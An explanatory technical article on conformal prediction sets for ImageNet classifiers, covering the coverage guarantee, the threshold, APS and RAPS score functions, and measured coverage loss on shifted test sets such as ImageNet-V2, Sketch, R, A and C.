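# Coverage of conformal prediction sets on shifted versions of ImageNet

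## What does a prediction set promise, and how is the promise tested on shifted images?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions. With an image classifier, it replaces the single best guess with a set of labels, the *prediction set*, which should contain the true label with a probability the user chooses beforehand. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the core idea around 1999. A simpler variant, split conformal prediction, followed in 2002 and is now the most widely used. It needs only the classifier's outputs on some labelled images, without retraining the classifier or having access to its internals.

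*Coverage* is the share of test images whose true label is in the prediction set, and *set size* is the average number of labels in a set. Neither is enough to judge a method by itself, because returning every label for every image would give perfect coverage but useless sets. The user chooses the *target coverage*, written 1 − α, which is most often 0.90 (α = 0.10).

The method is proven to reach the target under one condition on the data, which is that the images used to set it up and the images it is later applied to come from the same distribution. In practice this condition often fails, because cameras, subjects and styles change. Researchers commonly measure the effect of such changes on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare classifiers for well over a decade. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images, and several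 groups have built alternative test sets that keep the labels but change the images.

### From softmax output to a prediction set

An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 raw numbers, one per class. The softmax function exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the results, which gives 1,000 values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. These values have the form of probabilities, but they need not match how often the labels are correct. A 90 percent set built by adding labels from the most likely down until their softmax values pass 0.90 may therefore not contain the true label 90 percent of the time. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) tested this method with nine pretrained classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images, after a standard rescaling of the softmax values. The sets contained the true label between 88.5 and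 89.6 percent of the time, so all nine classifiers fell slightly short of 90 percent, and no theory predicts how large the shortfall would be for another classifier.

Split conformal prediction takes the softmax values as raw material of unknown quality and finds out on held-out images how far to trust them. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe, which comes to five steps:

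1. Take a trained classifier and set aside n labelled images that played no part in its training. These are the calibration images.
2. Choose a *score function* s(x, y), a rule that gives each image x and label y a number, higher when the label fits the image worse. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax probability of y.
3. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration image, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
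4. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the *cutoff* q. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels that score at or below the cutoff: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

With 25,000 calibration images and a target of 0.90, the threshold in step 4 is the 22,501st smallest score. If that score is 0.93 under the simplest score function, the set includes every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.07. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel might get one label, while a murky one might get five because the classifier divides its probability among squirrels, marmots and mink.

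The cutoff is the only result of calibration that is used later. This single number depends on the labels and difficulty of the calibration images and on how the classifier tends to behave.

### The guarantee and why it holds

If the calibration images and the new image come independently from one distribution, then

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in C(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper bound requires scores without ties, which adding a little random noise can ensure. With 25,000 calibration images, the two bounds are 0.00004 apart, so the expected coverage is almost exactly 0.90. The lower bound holds for any classifier and any score function. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. A bad classifier, however, produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that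 if the scores were pure random noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target. On ImageNet, each set would contain about 900 of the 1,000 labels.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which a shift breaks. Exchangeability means that shuffling the order of the n + 1 images (the calibration images and the new one) leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. If it holds, the new image's true-label score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores.

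With 19 calibration images, the sorted scores leave 20 equally likely slots for the new score: below the lowest, between any two neighbours, or above the highest. For α = 0.10, the cutoff is the ⌈20 × 0.9⌉-th smallest score, the 18th. Since 18 of the 20 slots lie below it, the new score lands at or below the cutoff with probability 18/20, or 0.90. For general n, the chance of landing at or below the k-th smallest score is k/(n + 1), and the k in step 4 is the smallest that makes this fraction at least 1 − α. Step 5 admits a label exactly when its score is at or below the cutoff, so the set contains the true label with this same probability. Ties can only raise the probability, so the lower bound still holds, and the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues allows for them.

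The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new image as part of the group. Without it, someone with ten calibration images would take the ninth-smallest score as the cutoff, because nine is 90 percent of ten, and would get coverage of 9/11, about 0.82. With fewer than nine calibration images, no finite cutoff reaches 0.90 coverage, so the method returns every label.

This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy or architecture. The 0.90 is marginal coverage, meaning an average over all the images that might arrive. It is not guaranteed for each image or class, and coverage for some classes can be far below 0.90.

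### What a shift changes

When the cutoff is set using ordinary ImageNet photographs but the new images are sketches, the rank argument fails at its first step. If the classifier is less sure of sketches than of photographs, the sketches' true-label scores tend to rank high among the photographs' scores, and more than a tenth of them fall above the cutoff. The theorem does not determine how many more.

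The coverage is still easy to write down. A true label is in its set if and only if its score is at or below q, so coverage on a shifted test set is the fraction of that set's true-label scores at or below the old cutoff. Write F_cal(t) for the share of true-label scores at or below t on ordinary ImageNet images, and F_shift(t) for the same share on the shifted ones. Then

coverage on the shifted set = F_shift(q)

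coverage gap ≈ F_cal(q) − F_shift(q),

where the *coverage gap* is target coverage minus measured coverage, and F_cal(q) equals the target up to sampling error. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, build their analysis on this reduction. Whether a shift alters the images or the frequencies of the classes, its effect on coverage goes through the distribution of scores, so for this purpose one can forget the images and compare two distributions on a line. They take the gap as an absolute value. The signed version is more informative for measurements, because a shift can also lower the scores near the cutoff and so raise coverage above the target.

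The coverage gap depends only on the share of each score distribution that lies below the cutoff. A shift could rearrange every score below the cutoff and leave coverage unchanged, while a slight general rise in scores could lower it a lot if many of them were just under the cutoff. General measures of the distance between distributions are therefore poor guides to lost coverage. Correia and Louizos show that the gap is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. This bound can be very loose. If a shift moved the lower 90 percent of scores to entirely new values that were still below the cutoff, the distance would be 0.9 and the gap zero. The cutoff also changes with α, so we can infer little about the gap at a target of 0.99 from the gap measured at 0.90.

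The formula does not use the scores of wrong labels. Those scores determine how large the sets are, so sets can grow under a shift and still miss the true label more often than before.

Computing F_shift(q) requires the true labels of the shifted images, which a benchmark provides. Without those labels, someone running a classifier on new images cannot compute the coverage gap. Correia and Louizos derive bounds on the gap from unlabelled images, using the scores of all candidate labels, but acknowledge that the bounds may be fairly loose when nothing is known about the shift.

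Coverage falls when the test images are harder than the images used to set the cutoff, but it holds when both are equally hard. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the second case with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which all their classifiers are less accurate. They calibrated on 5,000 of its images and tested on 5,000 others. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, dropped from 76.1 percent on the original validation images to 63.4 percent on ImageNet-V2, but coverage stayed at 0.900. The average set size rose from 2.57 labels to 7.80 with RAPS, a score function that penalises long lists of labels.

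### The five test sets

Most of the evidence on ImageNet comes from five alternative test sets. Four have *natural* shifts, meaning that someone collected different real images. The fifth, ImageNet-C, has *synthetic corruptions*, which are changes a program makes to existing images.

Of the shifted versions of ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 was meant to differ least from the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set that matched the original as closely as possible. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, chose ones uploaded in a similar period, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers check the labels under the original instructions.

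Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severity levels, giving 75 versions. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the effect from image to image, so each fog cloud is different. They saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so images with added noise also have slight compression damage.

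*Prompting without Panic* (2025) gives the sizes of the remaining three, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) briefly describes what sets each apart.

| Test set | Origin | Images | Classes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New Flickr photographs, gathered by the original procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 | Nothing on purpose; the photographs turned out slightly harder |
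| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches, gathered independently of the validation set | about 50,000 | 1,000 | Drawings in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions such as drawings and cartoons | 30,000 | 200 | Style and medium, in many forms |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 7,500 | 200 | Only hard cases remain |
| ImageNet-C | The ImageNet validation images after processing by a program | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather and digital effects |

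Results on ImageNet-C are easier to interpret than those on the other sets because each corrupted image has a clean version with the same label. Any change in score between the two comes from the corruption. In the natural sets, subject, composition, background and style may all differ from the validation images at once.

### The common protocol

Kasa and Taylor (2023) describe *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* as the first such evaluation with large datasets and models. They randomly chose half of the 50,000 validation images for calibration and used them to compute the cutoff. They then applied that cutoff to the other half, to check that coverage was near 0.90 on unshifted images, and to the shifted test sets. They did this ten times with new random halves and reported averages. Later work mostly follows this procedure.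 Kasa and Taylor tested ResNets and two families of vision transformer on V2, R, A and four of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) use the equal split, the fixed cutoff and the ten repetitions on all five test sets. Their classifiers are zero-shot vision-language models such as CLIP, which match an image to text descriptions of the classes without training on ImageNet labels.

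Small differences in method between papers can affect the results. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Sharma and Dutta therefore recompute the scores over those 200 labels and calibrate on validation images of the same classes, whereas Kasa and Taylor describe using one cutoff, from the full validation set, for all test sets. Restricting the labels excludes 800 wrong answers from the prediction sets, and Sharma and Dutta warn that the resulting set sizes are not directly comparable with those over 1,000 classes. Comparing coverage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A between the two papers also requires some caution.

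"Coverage on ImageNet-C" also refers to different test sets in different papers, because few papers on conformal prediction run all 75 versions. Kasa and Taylor chose Gaussian noise, motion blur, brightness and contrast. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, defocus blur and fog, over five random splits. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports on Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, and compares five estimators that account for shift against a baseline of plain split conformal prediction. Brightness is one of the milder corruptions, so an average that includes it will tend to look better.

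ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images, so when an experiment calibrates on 25,000 validation images and tests on all 50,000 corrupted ones, half of the test images are altered copies of calibration images. This overlap is probably harmless, because testing uses only a single number from calibration, and any one of the 25,000 images has almost no influence on that number.

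### How large a gap could chance produce?

Measured coverage would not be exactly 0.90 even without a shift. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and any particular draw puts the cutoff a little too high or too low. The test images are a finite sample as well. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of measured coverage under exchangeability. For one random split with n calibration and m test images, its standard deviation is very nearly

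√( α(1 − α) × (1/n + 1/m) ).

With α = 0.10, n = 25,000 calibration images and m = 10,000 test images, as for ImageNet-V2, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 0.0035. Most of this comes from the finite test set, which would give 0.003 on its own, while the calibration set alone would give 0.0019.

If V2 were a fresh sample from the original distribution, measured coverage would stay between about 0.893 and 0.907 in 95 percent of experiments. A gap of three points is more than eight standard deviations, too large to be due to chance, but a gap of half a point could well be. Recht and colleagues likewise concluded that chance could not explain the drops in accuracy they saw, which were far larger than the 95 percent confidence interval for 10,000 images of at most one point either way.

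The standard deviation is similar for the other sets, but falls to 0.0023 for a full ImageNet-C version with 50,000 images. It rises to about 0.0055 for the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, because the 200-class scheme leaves only about 5,000 calibration images. These figures are calculated assuming no shift, which is the appropriate assumption for judging whether a gap is real. The uncertainty in measured coverage is somewhat larger once coverage has fallen well below 0.90. At a coverage of 0.50, the sampling of 7,500 test images alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.006.

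Repeating the split ten times removes only part of the noise in the measured coverage. Each repetition draws a new calibration half from the same 50,000 images, but the shifted test images stay the same, so the noise they contribute doesn't average out. For V2, even an unlimited number of splits would lower the standard deviation only from 0.0035 to about 0.0033. The coverage values from different splits would scatter by only about 0.0013, so an interval computed from that scatter makes the result look more certain than it is. Sharma and Dutta state that their intervals describe variation over partitions of the same benchmark and don't account for the variation from drawing an independent dataset.

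This sampling error also doesn't account for the choices made in building the benchmark. Another team collecting 50,000 sketches would use different search terms and keep different images, and coverage on its set might differ by far more than 0.004. ImageNet-V2 gives some idea of how much such choices matter. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, all of them correctly labelled photographs from the same source, the classifiers regained almost exactly their original accuracy.

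## How do the three score functions build a set, and how does each respond to lost confidence?

The coverage guarantee holds for any score function, so on unshifted images the choice affects only which labels enter the sets and how many. On shifted images, the choice also affects coverage, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. All three score functions start from the same softmax values, written π(y) for label y.

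### The threshold score

The threshold score is the simplest choice from the calibration recipe:

s(x, y) = 1 − π(y).

With a cutoff q, the set holds every label whose softmax probability is at least 1 − q. Some authors call this method THR, and others call it LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". It is designed to keep sets small. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that if the softmax values were the true probabilities of the labels, no other rule would reach the same coverage with a smaller average set.

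Adding a label to any image's set increases the total set size by one and raises expected coverage in proportion to that label's probability. The smallest sets that reach 0.90 coverage overall therefore come from adding the most probable image–label pairs first and stopping at the target, which amounts to using one probability cutoff for all images. An image on which every label is improbable gets few labels or none, because adding them would raise coverage only slightly. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) object in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that using the same cutoff for easy and hard images can give poor coverage on the hard ones, even when the classifier has learned the correct probabilities.

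The cutoff also limits how large a set can be. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1/p labels can have probability p or more. With a probability cutoff of 0.35, no image can get more than two labels, however unsure the classifier is.

### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano and colleagues started from an imaginary classifier that knows the true probabilities. For each image, it would go down the labels from the most probable and stop once their sum reached 0.90. Easy images would get one or two labels and hard images many, and coverage would be at least 0.90 on every single image. No method can guarantee this without strong assumptions. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) imitate it with the softmax values:

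s(x, y) = (sum of π(y′) over all labels y′ more probable than y) + u · π(y).

Here u is either a random number between 0 and 1 or fixed at 1. With u = 1, the score is the total softmax probability of y and all labels ranked above it. Calibration then corrects for softmax values that are too high or too low. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets must hold 93 percent of the softmax probability to contain the true label 90 percent of the time, so the cutoff is 0.93.

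The random u makes scores comparable between images. The labels divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, each as long as its label's probability, and a label's score is a random point in its piece. If the softmax values are the true probabilities, the chance that a piece belongs to the true label equals the piece's length, so the true label's score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Romano and colleagues point out that this holds for easy and hard images alike.

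In the ideal case, a shift makes the classifier less confident and its accuracy falls by just as much as the new probabilities imply. The true-label scores are then still spread evenly from 0 to 1, so F_shift equals F_cal and APS coverage stays at the target. Coverage moves away from the target only if the probabilities become wrong, typically because accuracy falls further than confidence does.

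Real softmax values are only estimates, but APS still tends to spread coverage more evenly over test images than other common methods, according to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025).

### Regularized adaptive prediction sets

The disadvantage of APS is that its sets can be large. Kasa and Taylor tested two small vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on unshifted images, ViT-S at 81.30 percent and DeiT-S at 81.29. Threshold sets averaged 1.37 labels for ViT-S and 1.42 for DeiT-S, but APS sets averaged 4.53 and 90.53. A classifier can leave a little probability on each of hundreds of labels without losing accuracy, and APS then has to include many of those labels to reach a high cumulative sum.

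Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the order of these unlikely labels is mostly chance. When enough true labels land far down the list, the cutoff rises and the sets grow for all images. Their remedy, regularized APS or RAPS, charges for length:

s(x, y) = APS score + λ · max(0, rank(y) − k_reg).

The first k_reg labels carry no penalty, and each further rank adds λ to the score. Setting λ = 0 gives APS. With λ = 1 and a suitable k_reg, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no set is longer than the shortest fixed-length list of top labels that reaches the target coverage. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore moves the method from APS toward a fixed-length list.

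The penalty also limits set size. No label in the set can have a penalty above the cutoff q, so the set always has fewer than k_reg + q/λ labels. With k_reg = 2 and q = 1, that means at most 11 labels when λ = 0.1 and around a hundred when λ = 0.01.

### The same names for different procedures

Published set sizes for APS and RAPS depend on details that differ between papers, including randomization. Angelopoulos and colleagues draw u at random, and so do Dabah and Tirer (2024) in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. Kasa and Taylor give formulas without randomization, as do Sharma and Dutta.

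The RAPS settings vary more. Angelopoulos and colleagues pick λ and k_reg on extra held-out images to make the sets small. Kasa and Taylor use λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5 for convolutional networks, but λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2 for transformers. Sharma and Dutta use λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 1.

Three of these papers measured the same network, a ResNet-152, on unshifted ImageNet images at a target coverage of 0.90. Temperature scaling is a common way to adjust the softmax values before calibration.

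| Source | Random u | Temperature scaling | Threshold set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | yes | yes | 1.76 | 10.4 | 2.09 |
| Dabah and Tirer | yes | yes | 1.92 | 11.1 | 4.30 |
| Dabah and Tirer | yes | no | 1.95 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| Kasa and Taylor | no | none described | 1.79 | 6.37 | 2.98 |

The APS set sizes fall into two groups, depending on whether temperature scaling was used. Randomization seems to matter little, as Angelopoulos and colleagues remark that it changes a set by at most one label.

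The size of RAPS sets depends a good deal on λ and k_reg. When Angelopoulos and colleagues varied them on a ResNet-152, the average set had 3.9 labels at the setting Kasa and Taylor use for convolutional networks. With k_reg = 2, it had 2.4 labels at λ = 0.05 and 2.1 at λ = 0.2, and Kasa and Taylor's transformer setting lies between these two. The settings therefore explain part of why Kasa and Taylor report smaller RAPS sets for transformers than for ResNets.

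### A worked example with five labels

This example uses a classifier with five labels, A to E. The threshold score uses a probability cutoff of 0.35, which is a score cutoff of 0.65. APS and RAPS both use a score cutoff of 0.92 without randomization, and RAPS also uses λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2. APS and RAPS share a cutoff here to keep the arithmetic simple, but in practice calibration would give each score function its own.

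The classifier is sure of a clean image and unsure of a second one, whose probabilities are flattened:

| Label | Clean: probability | Clean: APS score | Clean: RAPS score | Flattened: probability | Flattened: APS score | Flattened: RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
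| D | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| E | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

On the clean image, the threshold set is {A}, and APS and RAPS both return {A, B}. On the flattened image, the threshold set is empty because no label has a probability above 0.30. If the true label is A, the set misses it even though the classifier ranked it first. APS returns four labels, and RAPS returns three because its penalty raises D's score from 0.90 to 1.10.

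If the probabilities in the table are correct, the chance of covering the true label is the sum of the probabilities of the labels in the set. For the threshold score, this chance falls from 0.80 on the clean image to zero on the flattened one. For RAPS it falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and for APS it is 0.90 on both images.

A third image is a confident error. The classifier outputs the same probabilities as for the clean image, but the true label is C. The three score functions use only the probabilities and their order, so they produce the same sets as before, {A} for the threshold score and {A, B} for the other two, none of which contains C. Covering C would require a looser cutoff, which would also enlarge the sets of other images. A flattened output, by contrast, changes the probabilities, and APS responds with a larger set.

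The APS and RAPS results depend on leaving out the first label whose score exceeds the cutoff. With randomization turned off, the published algorithm of Angelopoulos and colleagues keeps that label. Keeping it would add C to both clean sets and fix this particular error, but the sets would still miss a true label in fourth place.

Real data show the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues sorted 20,000 unshifted images by the rank a ResNet-152 gave the true label and measured coverage at each rank. The RAPS column uses λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 5.

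| Rank of true label | Share of images | Threshold coverage | APS coverage | RAPS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 2 to 3 | 12.9% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 4 to 6 | 3.6% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 7 to 10 | 1.7% | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 11 to 100 | 3.1% | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

A shift that lowers accuracy moves images down this table. Suppose the true label dropped from first place to ranks 4 to 6 for a tenth of all images, and coverage within each row stayed the same. Overall coverage would fall by 7.7 points with the threshold score, 2.7 with APS and 2.6 with RAPS. With a drop to ranks 7 to 10, the losses would be 10, 3.2 and 7.5 points. These estimates are rough, since a real shift would also change coverage within the rows. But they suggest that RAPS loses about as much coverage as APS when the true label falls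 a few ranks, and much more when it falls further.

### Threshold sets can shrink under shift

Sets built with the threshold score can shrink under distribution shift. Kasa and Taylor found that the average threshold set of ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, shrank from 1.19 labels on clean images to 0.95 on ImageNet-R. This contradicts their general finding that sets grow under shift.

An average set size below 1 means that some sets were empty. Since every nonempty set has at least one label, at least 5 percent of the sets must have been empty, and more if any had two labels. ImageNet-R's smaller number of classes, 200, can't fully explain the small sets, because the same classifier's sets also shrank, to 1.04 labels on average, on low-contrast images from all 1,000 classes.

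All four transformers had smaller threshold sets on ImageNet-R than on clean images, while both ResNets had larger ones (ResNet-50's grew from 2.05 labels to 3.37). The ResNets are less accurate on clean images, so they probably need a lower probability cutoff to reach 0.90 coverage there. More labels can then exceed that cutoff when the model spreads its probability more evenly across labels.

Kasa and Taylor read set size as a measure of uncertainty, but average set size is ambiguous with the threshold score. An average near 1 could come from a confident classifier, or from a mixture of empty sets and sets with more than one label.

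Empty sets can occur without shift. Dabah and Tirer measured an average threshold set size of 0.91 labels for a ResNet-50 on unshifted images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so some sets were empty. The network's accuracy was 94.6 percent. When a classifier is right more often than the coverage target of 0.90 requires, some sets have to leave out a correct top label to bring coverage down to the target.

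Without randomization, flattening the predicted probabilities cannot shrink an APS or RAPS set at a fixed cutoff, because each cumulative sum gets smaller and every label already in the set stays there. On ImageNet-R, ViT-B's average APS set size grew from 4.64 labels to 27.47, and its average RAPS set size grew from 1.54 to 3.20.

Kasa and Taylor's RAPS results for ResNets don't fit this pattern so well. On brightened images, ResNet-50's average APS set grew from 9.06 labels to 28.38, but its average RAPS set shrank from 3.78 to 2.53. Flattening alone can't shrink RAPS sets if the cutoff stays the same. A change of settings between the clean and shifted runs could, but the paper mentions none, so I would treat its RAPS figures for ResNets with some caution.

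### How the scores compare on average

Sharma and Dutta lowered a classifier's confidence without changing the images. They set the cutoff with the classifier choosing among only some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then let it choose among all of them. The test images still came from the original classes, so the added labels were all wrong and drew softmax probability away from the true label. With 750 labels added, the threshold score's coverage fell from 0.90 to between 0.78 and 0.80. APS lost at most 3.7 points, and only 0.2 points with CLIP, because most added labels rank below the true label and hardly change the sum of the probabilities above it.

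The main comparison, from August 2026, averages results over four natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R and A) and three families of zero-shot vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP). OpenCLIP uses the same approach as CLIP with openly available training data, while SigLIP learns to judge each image-text pair separately. The target coverage is 0.90.

| Score function | Coverage | Coverage gap | Set size |
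|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.698 | 0.202 | 1.99 |
| APS | 0.842 | 0.058 | 9.57 |
| RAPS | 0.818 | 0.082 | 4.32 |

The three scores rank in the same order as in the worked example, and none reaches the target coverage. RAPS gains 12 points of coverage over the threshold score, with 2.3 more labels per image. APS gains another 2.4 points over RAPS but adds another 5.3 labels per image. Sharma and Dutta regard RAPS as the best compromise.

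The classifiers choose among only 200 labels on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so the average set sizes can be used to compare the three scores with each other but not with results from other papers. These averages probably understate how large APS sets get with all 1,000 labels. The comparison also doesn't hold set size equal. A threshold score calibrated to a higher coverage target would return more labels and cover more images, so some of the APS lead may be due to its larger sets.

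Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) tested the same four natural shifts in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* and found worse results for RAPS. APS kept coverage at or near the target by enlarging its sets, while RAPS generally did about as badly as the threshold score. A difference in λ could explain the disagreement, and RAPS results under shift are hard to interpret without knowing λ. When Sharma and Dutta raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01 for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, the average RAPS set shrank from 17.2 labels to 8.4 and coverage fell from 0.849 to 0.813.

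### Why APS fails on SigLIP's own scores

The SigLIP results above use softmax values, but SigLIP was trained with a sigmoid function, which turns each label's raw output into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other labels. The 1,000 numbers need not sum to 1, and their total varies from image to image.

APS needs probabilities that sum to 1, as Romano and colleagues assume, but sigmoid scores may not. Suppose many calibration images have sigmoid scores of at least 0.90 for the true label, so the cutoff must be at least 0.90. On a harder image, the true label gets 0.30 and the other 999 labels get 0.0001 each. All 1,000 scores add up to about 0.40, so the cumulative sum never reaches the cutoff and the set contains every label.

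Sharma and Dutta found that APS sets built from these native scores averaged 568 labels on clean images, 721 on ImageNet-V2 and 940 on ImageNet-Sketch. Coverage on ImageNet-V2 was high, at 0.94, only because the sets contained most of the labels. Applying softmax to the same raw outputs reduced the average set on clean images to 4.95 labels.

RAPS is less affected because its penalty depends on rank and keeps growing even when the sum does not. Its sets had 42 labels on ImageNet-V2 and 64 on ImageNet-Sketch. The threshold score avoids the problem because it doesn't use a sum. Its sets averaged about 4 labels on ImageNet-V2 and 2 on ImageNet-Sketch, so they again got smaller on harder images.

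### What temperature scaling does to set size

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Accuracy doesn't change because the labels stay in the same order. T is usually chosen to make confidence match accuracy. Most networks are overconfident, so the chosen T is usually above 1.

Improving the probabilities with temperature scaling makes APS sets larger. Dabah and Tirer found a best T of 1.227 for the ResNet-152 in the table above. Applying it before calibration enlarged the average APS set from 6.34 labels to 11.1 and the RAPS set from 2.71 to 4.30, while the threshold set barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.92. Coverage on unshifted images stayed at 0.90 throughout, as guaranteed. The larger APS sets covered the classes more evenly. Among the 5 percent of classes furthest from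 the target, the average deviation fell from 16.0 points to 13.8.

Fillioux and colleagues applied T = 1.1 to eight large pretrained models. APS sets grew on all eight. With DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained without labels and then fitted with an ImageNet classifier, they grew from 7.50 labels to 10.46, and the growth was spread across many images rather than a few extreme cases. Threshold sets changed by at most 0.02 labels. RAPS sets grew on five models, shrank on two and stayed the same on one. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that, for aerial photographs, the effect on threshold sets was negligible and APS and RAPS sets grew.

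The threshold score is stable because its sets depend only on how image–label pairs rank by probability across all images. A transformation that preserves this ranking leaves every set unchanged once the cutoff is recalculated, and a mild temperature nearly preserves it. With APS, flattening the distribution moves probability into the long tail of unlikely labels. The recalculated cutoff is lower, but on many images the cumulative sums fall even further, so more labels fit under it.

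The threshold score can still lose coverage under a shift that flattens the probabilities. Temperature scaling changes the probabilities for both the calibration and test images, so the cutoff adjusts, but a shift changes only the test images, after calibration has fixed the cutoff.

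## How much coverage is lost on ImageNet-V2, a near copy of the original test set?

On ImageNet-V2, threshold sets calibrated for 90 percent coverage contain the true label about 81 percent of the time, and APS sets contain it 86 to 90 percent of the time. The loss is large for a test set meant to repeat the original. It probably comes from how the images were picked, which researchers have argued about since 2019.

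### How the new images were picked

Recht and colleagues had far more Flickr candidates than they needed. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images for one class and asked them to select the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is the image's *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the label. Every grid also contained some original validation images, so those have selection frequencies too.

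For each class, the team then drew ten candidates with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the original images. If 30 percent of the original teapots had a selection frequency between 0.8 and 1, three of the ten new teapots would come from that range. Finally, the team checked the selected images and removed those with wrong labels.

All the classifiers tested did worse on the ImageNet-V2 images, and most lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the classifier's five most probable labels, fell by 8.2 points on average. Top-5 accuracy is a kind of coverage, because the five labels form a prediction set that has the same size for every image.

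The same pool of candidates also yielded two easier test sets:

| Rule for picking ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Any image with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| The ten highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

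The conformal prediction results below appear to use the first version, because Kasa and Taylor report an accuracy of 66.95 percent for ResNet-152 and Recht and colleagues measured 67.0 percent for it on the matched set. The third version would probably show little or no coverage gap, because even lists of exactly five labels cover more of its images than of the originals.

Recht and colleagues also considered whether the field had overfitted to the validation set after years of choosing models by their scores on it. Such overfitting could affect conformal prediction, which computes its cutoff from the same images. If classifiers did unusually well on them, the cutoff would be too strict for any new image, even without a shift. Each point of accuracy gained on the original set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas the usual kind of overfitting should make recent models gain less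 on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

### Did noisy measurements make the images harder?

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to the matching step. With about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency only estimates the true one, the share of workers who would select the image if an unlimited number were asked. The errors average zero for any given image, but they don't cancel out among images chosen by their measured frequencies.

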